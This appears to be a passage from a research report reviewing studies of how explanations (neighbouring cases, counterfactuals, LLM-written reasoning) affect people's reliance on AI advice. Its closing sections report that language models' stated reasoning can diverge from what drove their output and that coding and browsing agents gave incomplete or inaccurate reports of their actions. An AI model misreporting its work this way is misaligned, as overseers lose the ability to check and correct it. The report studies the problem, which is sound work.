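*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways of selecting cases. A system can show the nearest case with the predicted label, which justifies the prediction. It can show the nearest case from every class and leave out the prediction, which the paper calls neutral support. Or it can pair the nearest case from the predicted class with the furthest case from the other class, which makes the prediction look obvious. In a simulation with pictures of fictional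 insects, the simulated person chose the model's answer every time when this third method was combined with the researchers' own similarity measure. Liu and colleagues used the method only as a test and warn that it would probably cause overreliance.

Even an honest selection can fail if the model's idea of similarity differs from the operator's. An accurate model for telling butterflies from moths may retrieve a nearest neighbour that looks nothing like the insect in question, because it relies on patterns that people don't notice. To reduce this gap, Liu and colleagues asked people which of two images was closer to a third, and trained the network on these judgements as well as on the labels. For a reference image r, an image p that people judged closer and an image q that they judged further away, the added penalty is:

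max(0, d(r, p) − d(r, q) + 1)

The penalty is zero when the distance from p to r is at least 1 less than the distance from q to r. With neighbours from the retrained network, laypeople identified pneumonia on chest X-rays with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with neighbours from an ordinary network. For butterflies and moths, the gain was 34.8% over ordinary neighbours and 17.8% over a random baseline, so the ordinary neighbours were worse than the random baseline. Participants did not see the model's predictions, so these results cover how well the examples work as evidence, not how people rely on advice.

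A developer could more easily leave the original model unchanged and use a second model to find similar-looking examples. Liu and colleagues call this persuasion, because the examples would have no connection to how the original model reached its output. In this report's terms, the explanation would be convincing but unfaithful.

The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. With only five neighbours, one error changes the share who deteriorated by 20 percentage points. If patient A's deterioration was a clerical mistake, the true share is 40% and the neighbours no longer support the alarm. Even a correctly recorded outcome can mislead if treatment changed it. Patient B may have been in real danger but stayed stable because a nurse responded quickly to the same two signs. A nurse who took B's outcome as a reason to wait would then be mistaken, and only the notes on B's treatment could reveal this.

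### Examples against feature contributions

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while using both kinds of explanation. Half judged whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000, from details such as age, occupation and working hours. The other half read online biographies and chose each subject's profession from five options.

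All participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with AI advice, eight with LIME contributions and eight with the two nearest training cases. For each neighbour, they saw the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers deliberately included many errors, so the advice was wrong in six of the 16 cases.

Participants overrode the advice in three ways. Some already had a strong view of the answer, like the participant who knew that certain truck drivers are well paid and ignored a contrary prediction. Some used their knowledge of the features to find fault with the explanation, such as when it highlighted "university" but left out that the person was only an adjunct. Others noticed signs that the model was unreliable on the kind of case they were judging.

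Highlighted words and examples affected these routes differently. The highlights distracted people from the biography, and one participant complained of thinking less because of them. People also found exact weights hard to judge, and some rejected correct advice over a trivial disagreement about one weight. With examples, people could read the case first and form their own view. They sometimes learned from the examples too. One participant correctly rejected the label "teacher" after noticing that the person's biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the biographies of two similar people, both professors.

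The published counts for the two tasks can be added together to give a and b from the formula in the first section:

| | No AI | Feature-based | Example-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice is right (a) | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy when advice is wrong (b) | 44% | 21% | 44% |
| Overall accuracy | 61% | 63% | 71% |

People shown feature contributions and people shown examples were equally accurate when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, those shown examples did about as well as they had alone, but those shown feature contributions did far worse.

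Most of this advantage came from decisions where the model had also been wrong about both neighbours. This happened in 23 of the 78 decisions where the advice was wrong, and participants reached the correct answer in 20 of those 23, compared with only 14 of the other 55. The model was never wrong about both neighbours when its advice was right. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing how the model had performed on similar cases, and they offered much less protection when it had handled at least one of those cases correctly.

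Chen and colleagues use this to explain why Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples in an earlier experiment. Wang and Yin showed participants only cases that the model had predicted correctly, so participants could not see where it tended to fail.

The overall result looks less impressive at a normal error rate. In the study, people shown examples were right 71% of the time, compared with 62.5% if they had followed all the advice. But the two models are right about 78% of the time on ordinary data. If a and b stayed the same, people shown examples would also be right about 78% of the time, no better than the models alone, and people shown feature contributions would be right about 73% of the time.

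Chen and colleagues describe their numbers as exploratory. Most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning, and none were experts in either task. The study also had no group that received predictions without explanations, so it can't show whether examples improved on predictions alone or only did less harm than LIME. Participants' preferences didn't reliably match their accuracy. Eleven preferred feature contributions and ten preferred examples, but seven of those eleven were more accurate with examples.

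### Introducing therapists to a system

Operators can also learn about a system from examples before they rely on it. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, built a system that rates how well stroke patients lift a hand to the mouth. Ten therapists ranked three kinds of explanation for learning about such a system, and examples came first, narrowly ahead of counterfactuals.

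The resulting display shows the five nearest neighbours on a map of the training data. A therapist can click on a neighbour to see an image of that patient, how well the model did on the case, and how much human therapists agreed about it. The level of agreement helps the therapist deal with doubtful labels, because a case that therapists disagreed about is weak evidence. However, all the data came from 15 patients, so the choice of neighbours was narrow.

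Sixteen therapists then used the system in two conditions, one with feature contributions only and one that added the interactive examples as an introduction. In each condition, they assessed eight cases, first alone and then with advice that was wrong half the time.

Lee and colleagues report in the abstract of one version that the examples raised the ratio of right decisions by 2.7% and lowered the ratio of wrong ones by 0.7%. The two figures cannot both be correct, because every decision was either right or wrong. The results table gives 88.9% right decisions without the examples and 89.6% with them, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. Sixteen therapists each judged eight cases, which gives 128 decisions per condition, so the difference amounts to about one decision. Even if all the decisions were independent, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 8 points in either direction.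 The study is therefore compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or some harm.

Its other results are no stronger. Wrong advice lowered the therapists' F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed faults against false ones) by 11 points without the examples and by 7 points with them. But the two conditions differed before the advice was given, when therapists in the example condition scored 86 and the others scored 81. Assessments took an average of 45 seconds with the examples and 60 without. In both conditions, therapists scored slightly lower with the advice than alone, which is unsurprising because half the advice was wrong.

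### Adjusting each example to fit the present case

When no past case closely matches the current one, the operator has to guess how much the differences matter. Property valuers routinely handle this problem by taking the sale prices of similar houses, called comparables, and adjusting each for differences such as floor area. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to AI predictions in *Comparables XAI*.

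Their software draws a path from the comparable to the present house and splits it into steps. It fits the steps so that the price changes along the way match what the AI model would predict. It also favours paths that change few attributes at a time, change each attribute only once, avoid reversals and keep the steps similar in size. In one of their illustrations, the comparable sold for $600,000:

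| Step | Change in price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Raise condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Move from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from the centre | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

(The amounts are rounded.) A second comparable, which sold for $710,000, comes to $662,300 after its own adjustments. Weighting the two by similarity gives an estimate of $620,200. The model's direct prediction for the house was only $504,600, and the screen also shows that the model priced both comparables below their sale prices. A valuer who sees this has reason to think the prediction is too low. The valuer might also question the last step, which adds $44,800 for being about 80 metres closer to the centre.

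Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 330 people online, who estimated house prices or salaries. All of them saw between one and four comparables, along with one of four aids:

- a similarity-weighted average of the comparables' values
- a single straight-line formula fitted across the comparables
- a one-step adjustment of each comparable, based on LIME
- the step-by-step adjustments

Participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value. With step-by-step adjustments, the midpoint of the range was significantly closer to the true value (p < 0.0001) and the range was narrower (p = 0.0008) than with the other three aids, which did not differ noticeably from one another. Errors were smaller with two comparables than with one, but rose again between three and four. Participants did not find the comparables easier to use with step-by-step adjustments.

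This is good evidence that adjusted examples help laypeople estimate a number. It is weaker evidence about reliance, because Zhang and colleagues did not separately report how people performed when the model was badly wrong. Every group also saw comparables, so no group received advice without an explanation. In an earlier round with 25 students, one participant said that after a few practice cases he was convinced by the adjusted prices and felt too lazy to open the detailed steps. An operator who stops checking the steps would not notice when one of them is wrong.

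Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals. They liked seeing one attribute change at a time, which matches how they work, and one treated a very large adjustment as a sign that the comparable was not similar enough. Another pointed out that the houses along the path do not exist and have no market price. Only the starting price comes from a real sale, and every step after it comes from the model whose prediction the valuer is checking.

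## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, like the adjustments in *Comparables XAI*, relies on an invented case, which is close to the real one but has a different output. The operator usually sees only the difference between the two, for instance that no alarm would have sounded if the lactate had been 2.0.

### Finding the nearest case with a different output

The best-known method comes from Wachter and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). When developers train a model, they keep the training cases fixed and adjust the model's internal weights. To find a counterfactual, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the case:

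min over x′, max over λ: λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is the invented one, f is the model and y′ is the target output, such as a score of 0.50. The first term penalises distance between the invented case's score and the target, and the second penalises distance between the invented case and the real one. In practice, the software solves for x′, then raises λ, the weight on reaching the target, and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

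The result depends heavily on how the developer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input normally varies, then adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the median gap between individual values and the middle value.

Suppose a version of the patient alarm uses the measurements themselves. The patient takes 28 breaths a minute, has a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L and scores 0.72. Near this patient, the score falls by 0.02 for each breath fewer and by 0.11 for each mmol/L less lactate. The median absolute deviations are 2.5 breaths and 0.5 mmol/L. Each of these changes brings the score down to 0.50, which silences the alarm:

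| Change | Distance (sum of scaled changes) | Sum of squared scaled changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate from 4.0 to 2.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Breathing from 28 to 17 | 4.4 | 19.4 |
| Breathing from 28 to 23 and lactate from 4.0 to 2.9 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The suggested distance is a simple sum of the changes, and the nearest counterfactual it gives changes only lactate. If the changes are squared before they are added, the nearest counterfactual alters both readings a little. Counterfactuals chosen with the simple sum tend to change few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to read.

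A poor choice of distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With unscaled squared distances, the search returned a race of 0.3, although the data recorded race only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling the inputs brought the grade averages back to normal.

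Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, count more than 350 algorithms proposed since 2017. Many constrain the search. Some keep the invented case plausible by requiring it to resemble real cases or follow known causal links between inputs. Others allow only changes a person could make, which rules out advising an applicant to become younger or to have owned a home for less time.

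Plausibility matters most for images. A change too small for people to notice can make an image model switch its answer, and this is technically a counterfactual. A radiologist would learn nothing from it, because the two X-rays would look identical.

### Several true answers

In the original yes-or-no version of the alarm, either normal lactate (a score of 0.35) or normal breathing (0.45) would have kept it silent. Each counterfactual changes only one input, so a developer has to decide which to show. A nurse who sees only the one about lactate might conclude that breathing played no part.

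Some of Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race, which shows that the network's predictions for those students depended on it. But, as they point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs that the output depends on.

The software can offer several counterfactuals by starting the search from different random points and keeping each distinct solution it finds. Some methods also favor solutions that differ from one another. The operator then sees more of the changes that would alter the output, but has more to read.

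### Changing a reading is not treating the patient

Like a feature contribution, a counterfactual describes only the model, but a nurse could easily take "with normal breathing, no alarm would have sounded" as advice to slow the patient's breathing. Giving an opioid would do that, lowering the score to 0.45 and stopping the alarm, but it might put the patient in more danger.

The explanation may not even predict the score after successful treatment. High lactate often comes with acidic blood, which makes patients breathe faster, so a treatment that lowered lactate would probably slow breathing too. The score would then be closer to 0.20 than to the 0.35 in the explanation. The search in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* ignores such links because it treats inputs as independent. The paper says that counterfactuals built on an accurate causal model may eventually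 help doctors choose a treatment, but that such models are difficult to create.

However, assuming that inputs are independent is reasonable when looking for errors in the data. A loose sensor changes one reading without affecting the others, and the search considers this kind of change. Wachter and colleagues list checking for inaccurate data among the main uses of their method.

### A refused applicant and an operator need different things

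Wachter and colleagues wrote mainly for people affected by automated decisions. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know how to get a different decision next time (researchers call this recourse), while an operator wants to know whether the current decision is right.

A counterfactual can help an operator by giving the margin in units the operator can check. Suppose another patient scores 0.52, and the alarm would have stayed silent at 27 breaths a minute instead of 28. A count can easily be off by one, so the nurse should count again. For the patient who scores 0.72, the count would have to be off by 11, so an ordinary counting error would not explain the alarm. A score of 0.52 alone shows that the patient is close to the threshold, but not which reading to check or how large an error would matter.

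This margin concerns only the model's decision, and a model can be wrong about a case far from its boundary.

Constraints that suit an applicant can also make an explanation less useful to an operator. Recourse methods usually hold age fixed because nobody can change it. But if a clerk typed 82 instead of 28, age is the input the operator most needs to see. Banks also limit what they tell applicants, partly to stop them from gaming the system, whereas a hospital has much less reason to hide how the alarm works from its nurses.

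Experiments on recourse therefore measure different outcomes. Upadhyay and colleagues asked people online to act as career counsellors for students rejected for internships. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and participants chose up to four courses to raise these ratings so that the student could reapply successfully in as few semesters as possible. To explain the rejection, the researchers showed participants either a counterfactual with ratings that would have succeeded or a ranked list of the three most important skills.

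In the first experiment, the 100 participants got similar shares of students accepted with counterfactuals (78.5%) and with the list (77.2%). The results differed when the course timetable did not suit the counterfactual, because following it then took three semesters when another combination of courses would have taken two. Successful plans took 2.90 semesters on average with counterfactuals and 2.47 with the list. Most people simply followed the counterfactual. Even so, 74% of them preferred it.

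In another experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues showed two counterfactuals side by side. Acceptance rose to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for the list. But when neither counterfactual suited the timetable, successful plans took 2.95 semesters, against 2.36 with the list. With two examples, people were better at finding a plan that worked but still tended to overlook faster plans that neither example showed.

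These findings do not show whether counterfactuals help nurses reject false alarms. The counsellors had no reason to ask whether the hiring model was right, because their students had to satisfy it either way, and the experiments measured no outcome that corresponds to rejecting wrong advice. Upadhyay and colleagues warn that findings about people who make decisions do not carry over neatly to people who are subject to them. Findings about people subject to decisions do not carry over neatly to decision-makers either.

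They also cite a discouraging study of operators, in which judges assessing defendants before trial initially misinterpreted the counterfactuals, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise.

### Therapists and laypeople judging stroke patients

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested counterfactuals on the same task as the therapist study in the previous section, rating how well stroke patients lift a hand to the mouth. Seven therapists, averaging almost 13 years' experience, and ten students without such experience watched videos. They first rated each movement without the AI, then saw the AI's rating with an explanation and could change their answer.

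Every participant used two displays. One had a chart of the three most important features, comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other had the same chart plus written counterfactuals, such as how much less the shoulder and elbow would have to move for the AI to rate the range of motion as limited instead of full. The experiment therefore measures what counterfactuals add to the chart. No display showed counterfactuals alone or the AI's advice without an explanation.

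Each display came with eight decisions per person, and the AI was wrong in five of them. The headline result is that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure is actually the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136. It combines a large fall in overreliance with a rise in underreliance:

| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases of following wrong advice | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 |
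| More cases of rejecting right advice | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 |

In the first section's formula, b rose by 46 percentage points across all participants and a fell by 20. The net effect was positive because the AI was wrong so often. If both changes stayed the same, counterfactuals would lower accuracy whenever the advice was right more than 70% of the time. For the therapists alone, that threshold is about 52%. The AI's F1 scores on ordinary data were 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for unnecessary movements of other joints, so in normal use it would be right far more often than in the experiment. People might reject less advice from a system that rarely failed, so these thresholds are only rough.

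A second set of results suggests a much smaller benefit. Lee and Chew compared each group's F1 score before and after it saw wrong advice:

| F1 points lost after wrong advice | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Features and counterfactuals | 2.8 | 14.0 |

On this measure, counterfactuals reduced the loss by 5.8 F1 points for therapists and 4.0 for laypeople. Yet laypeople's final decisions differed between the displays by 28 out of 50, or 56 percentage points. F1 points and shares of decisions are different units, but the gap is so wide that the answers given with each display may have differed before anyone saw the AI's rating, perhaps because the cases shown with one display were easier. The before-and-after comparison is a better measure of the explanation's effect, and it still favours counterfactuals. It also shows that wrong advice harmed both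 groups with either display, laypeople much more than therapists.

Counterfactuals gave extra protection but slowed decisions, which took 75 seconds on average with them and 57 without (70 and 49 for therapists). Participants found the display with counterfactuals less useful, more frustrating and more work. They also trusted it less, rating it 45 out of 100 compared with 74 for features alone. The lower rating was closer to the AI's actual accuracy of 37.5%.

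Lee and Chew argue that counterfactuals make people think harder about the advice. The extra time people took fits this account, but any additional text might have slowed them down and made them more doubtful, whatever its content. A fairer test would give the other group an equally long text without counterfactuals.

### Learning how a system behaves

Much of the other evidence concerns how well people can predict an AI system's output. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict whether an app would classify someone as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used the person's sex, body weight, units of alcohol, how long they had been drinking, and whether their stomach was full or empty.

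Participants judged 40 cases. After each answer, they saw the app's decision and one of three messages. A counterfactual explanation might be that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five, and a causal explanation that he was over the limit because he drank five. The control group saw only a description of the outcome. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

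| | Counterfactual | Causal | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (total score) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (total score) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's output significantly more accurately than the control group, but by fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. Predictions were not significantly more accurate with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. Counterfactual explanations still scored significantly higher on satisfaction and trust, so people's ratings exaggerated the practical difference between the two.

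Warren and colleagues also expected categories, such as a full or empty stomach, to be easier to understand than continuous quantities, such as weight. They cite psychological research in which people imagining how an accident could have been avoided rarely changed continuous quantities like speed. Participants did predict more accurately when asked to consider categories, and their accuracy improved between the two rounds for categories but not for continuous quantities. The advantage for categories was about the same in all three groups, so it does not show that counterfactuals work better with categories. Categories may have been easier partly because there were fewer values to learn, since the cases contained 60 different drinking times but only two states of the stomach.

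For a nurse, this would favour "if the patient were not on oxygen" over "if lactate were 2.0 instead of 4.0", if both were true and equally relevant. But participants in the experiment were never asked to accept or reject the app's advice. They saw the explanation only after answering, so it could teach them about the app but not influence their decision on that case.

The same question about outcomes applies to image counterfactuals. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested them with 118 people without medical expertise. Their method uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces altered images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to make its images more realistic. In principle, a radiologist could then compare a patient's X-ray with a version that the model would classify as healthy. The radiologists in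 Senoner and colleagues' experiment had no such comparison image. However, the healthy version is computer-generated, not an earlier scan of the same chest.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) lists the GANterfactual experiment among those in which counterfactuals improved an objective measure of how well people understood an AI system. That measure is a performance outcome, whereas trust was a perception that participants reported on a rating scale. Better understanding of an image model may help a radiologist catch its errors, but it is not the same as a more accurate diagnosis. The participants were also laypeople, so their results cannot show what a radiologist would do with the images.

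### Ranges instead of single values

Most counterfactuals give one exact value for each changed input, but an interval counterfactual gives a range. An interval counterfactual for the measured version of the patient alarm might be that the alarm would have been silent with 26 to 28 breaths a minute and a lactate between 1.5 and 2.0. A nurse can check whether a repeated reading falls within its range, even if it doesn't match an exact value.

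The range must include only readings that would not trigger the alarm. Otherwise, it misleads the nurse about where the boundary lies. Only some methods guarantee that every point in the range changes the output.

Röber and colleagues randomly assigned 236 people online to receive no explanation, SHAP contributions, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. In the first round, participants saw the details of a Dutch house, an AI system's price prediction and any explanation they had been assigned, then estimated the true price. The counterfactuals described a similar house that the AI would have valued at €50,000 less.

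Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations, and the effect was small (about 0.16 standard deviations). The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues describe intervals as clearly superior. The single-value group's advantage over the control group fell just short of significance (p = 0.079), so these results are weak grounds for preferring intervals to single values.

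In the second round, participants predicted both the true price and the AI's estimate before seeing any explanation. The groups did not differ significantly on either. In the last round, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group when all ten details were visible, but not when three were hidden.

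People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so choosing the AI more often was probably sensible on average. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, and they acknowledge they cannot tell whether the extra reliance was warranted.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) directly compared ranges with single values in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*. They asked 252 laypeople to imagine applying for a loan and tested how well they understood the system that rejected applications. Participants understood the system significantly better with ranges than with single values, and answered more confidently. The format (numbers, sentences or pictures) did not significantly affect understanding, but it did affect how long people took to answer.

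This is stronger evidence that ranges explain a model's boundary better than single values. An operator could use a range to judge how much a doubtful reading matters. But the participants were playing applicants, so their confidence was about what the system would approve.

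## Written explanations from language models

A developer can test an interval counterfactual by running the model on readings inside the range. Written explanations usually cannot be tested this way because a language model generates them like any other text, without measuring how the output came about.

### How the text arises

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The explanation can come after the answer or before it. When the answer comes first, the probability of the whole text is:

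P(answer | case) × P(explanation | case, answer)

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. The model generates text that would plausibly follow the answer, so if it has given a wrong diagnosis, the explanation is often an argument for that diagnosis.

When the reasoning comes first, as in a chain of thought, the order reverses:

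P(reasoning | case) × P(answer | case, reasoning)

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, those steps become part of the input for the answer, so they can change it. But they may not describe the calculation inside the network, which might have led to the same answer regardless of the steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) both cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what drove its output. The operator may not see the full reasoning either. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median recorded passage of reasoning was only 40 characters long, which suggests that the software kept summaries.

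An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the operator can check its argument. If the text describes a bright rim around a lesion, a radiologist can look for the rim, whether or not it influenced the model.

The other three types are more closely tied to the model or its data. SHAP computes its bars by running the model on altered inputs, a nearest-neighbour search returns a real patient, and anyone with access to the model can rerun a counterfactual. A language model can produce text that resembles all three without running the alarm model or searching its data. For the hypothetical patient alarm, it might write: "Lactate was the main reason for this alarm. Similar patients usually deteriorated. With normal lactate, the score would have been 0.45." The first sentence happens to be true, and the second refers to no particular patients. The third is false, because the score would have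 been 0.35, but a nurse could not tell from the text. A developer can reduce this risk by calculating the contributions, neighbours or counterfactuals first and using the language model only to put them into words.

An explanation's tone is no guide to accuracy either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that language models can make an explanation more or less persuasive regardless of their confidence in the answer.

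### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 published cases, which gave 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

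- a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
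| Right diagnosis followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(For the list, following means giving its first diagnosis. The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was right or wrong.)

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning was significantly more accurate than the group without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a single diagnosis, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 14.2 points.

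The third row also gives the radiologists' accuracy when GPT-4 was right, and the overall results put an upper limit on their accuracy when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues say that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. If the group with step-by-step reasoning scored below 80% overall, it was right in at most about 37% of the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, even though it rejected 70% of the wrong advice.

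Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. The figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists followed a wrong single diagnosis about as rarely as a wrong diagnosis with reasoning. They also followed 94% of the right diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, so the faults don't seem to have deterred them.

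Part of the 7.2-point advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and that extra right answer could account for up to about 4.5 points. The advantage remained significant when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right (p = 0.016). It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning. There were only eight such cases, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

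The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors routinely write such lists, called differential diagnoses, to avoid settling on one explanation too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. They cite 1978 research on fault trees, branching diagrams of what could have gone wrong, and suggest that the more options a list shows, the more complete it wrongly seems. GPT-4's list omitted the right diagnosis in four of the 20 cases.

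GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. In three of them its second was right, yet radiologists mostly still chose the first. The ranking may have led them to trust the first diagnosis too much. GPT-4 did not calculate explicit probabilities to rank the diagnoses, and its third, fourth and fifth suggestions were never right.

The GPT-4 version dates from February 2024, so it was already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025. Current models are much stronger. Spitzer and colleagues think the list might work better with a more accurate model. A stronger model would also make different mistakes, which radiologists might find harder to spot.

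### Puzzles in pictures and in words

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on two kinds of reasoning problem. One was RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. The other was logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The participants were university students with science and engineering backgrounds.

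In the first study, 27 students solved RAVEN puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, either prose or a heatmap. The explanation made them significantly more confident but no more accurate.

The second study randomly assigned 100 students to five groups, four of which saw AI answers that were right for six of the ten puzzles. When the AI was wrong, students who also saw a written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. The difference across the four groups was not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format.

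People who read prose followed the AI's right answers more often than people who saw probabilities (84.2% against 75.8%), so the better format would depend on how often the AI is right. With these rates, the first section's formula gives higher accuracy for probabilities when the AI is right 60% of the time, but prose would give higher accuracy above about 72%.

The LSAT study had 80 students in four groups, and the AI was again right 60% of the time:

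| | Answer only | Written by the AI | Written by an expert | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Recovery from errors | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's written explanations were clearly best. Students who read them were significantly more accurate than every other group, and theirs was the only group to beat the AI alone. They still failed to correct more than half of its errors. (The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

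A reader can compare a written argument about an LSAT question directly with the question's wording, but must first translate an explanation of a RAVEN puzzle back into shapes and positions. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues said this kind of difference, which they called cognitive modality, mediated the effect. The more cautious August 2026 revision concludes that the form of support should match the task and the available evidence, and lists the match between words and task as only one possible reason for the effect. The two studies also used different models, and the probabilities were less informative on the LSAT, where the AI was often very confident in wrong answers.

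Some judgements have no such argument to check. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition. Recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation did not improve decisions, but it made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations and less likely to challenge wrong advice.

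### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by editing files or sending emails. Before some actions, the software asks a person for approval. The advice is then the proposed action, and approving a bad one may do damage that nobody can undo. The reviewer may have four kinds of evidence:

- The agent's stated reason. The reviewer can check whether it fits the task, but it has the same weaknesses as any other written explanation.
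- The proposed change, such as the edited lines of a file or the exact recipient of an email. This is easy to check if the screen shows what will happen, but many prompts show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command, "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code the script contains.
- A log of earlier actions. The surrounding software records these, so the agent does not compose them. The reviewer still has to find the few entries that matter.
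- A cited source. The reviewer can open it and look for the claim, but it won't reveal relevant sources that the agent never consulted.

Agents' own reports leave out most of what their logs record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports with logs in 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is expected, since readers don't need to know every file the agent opened. But reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done.

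Using a second language model to check the report may not help much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions about how often reports are false.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, a participant believed the agent's account that it had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. Of three types of summary, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements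 and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

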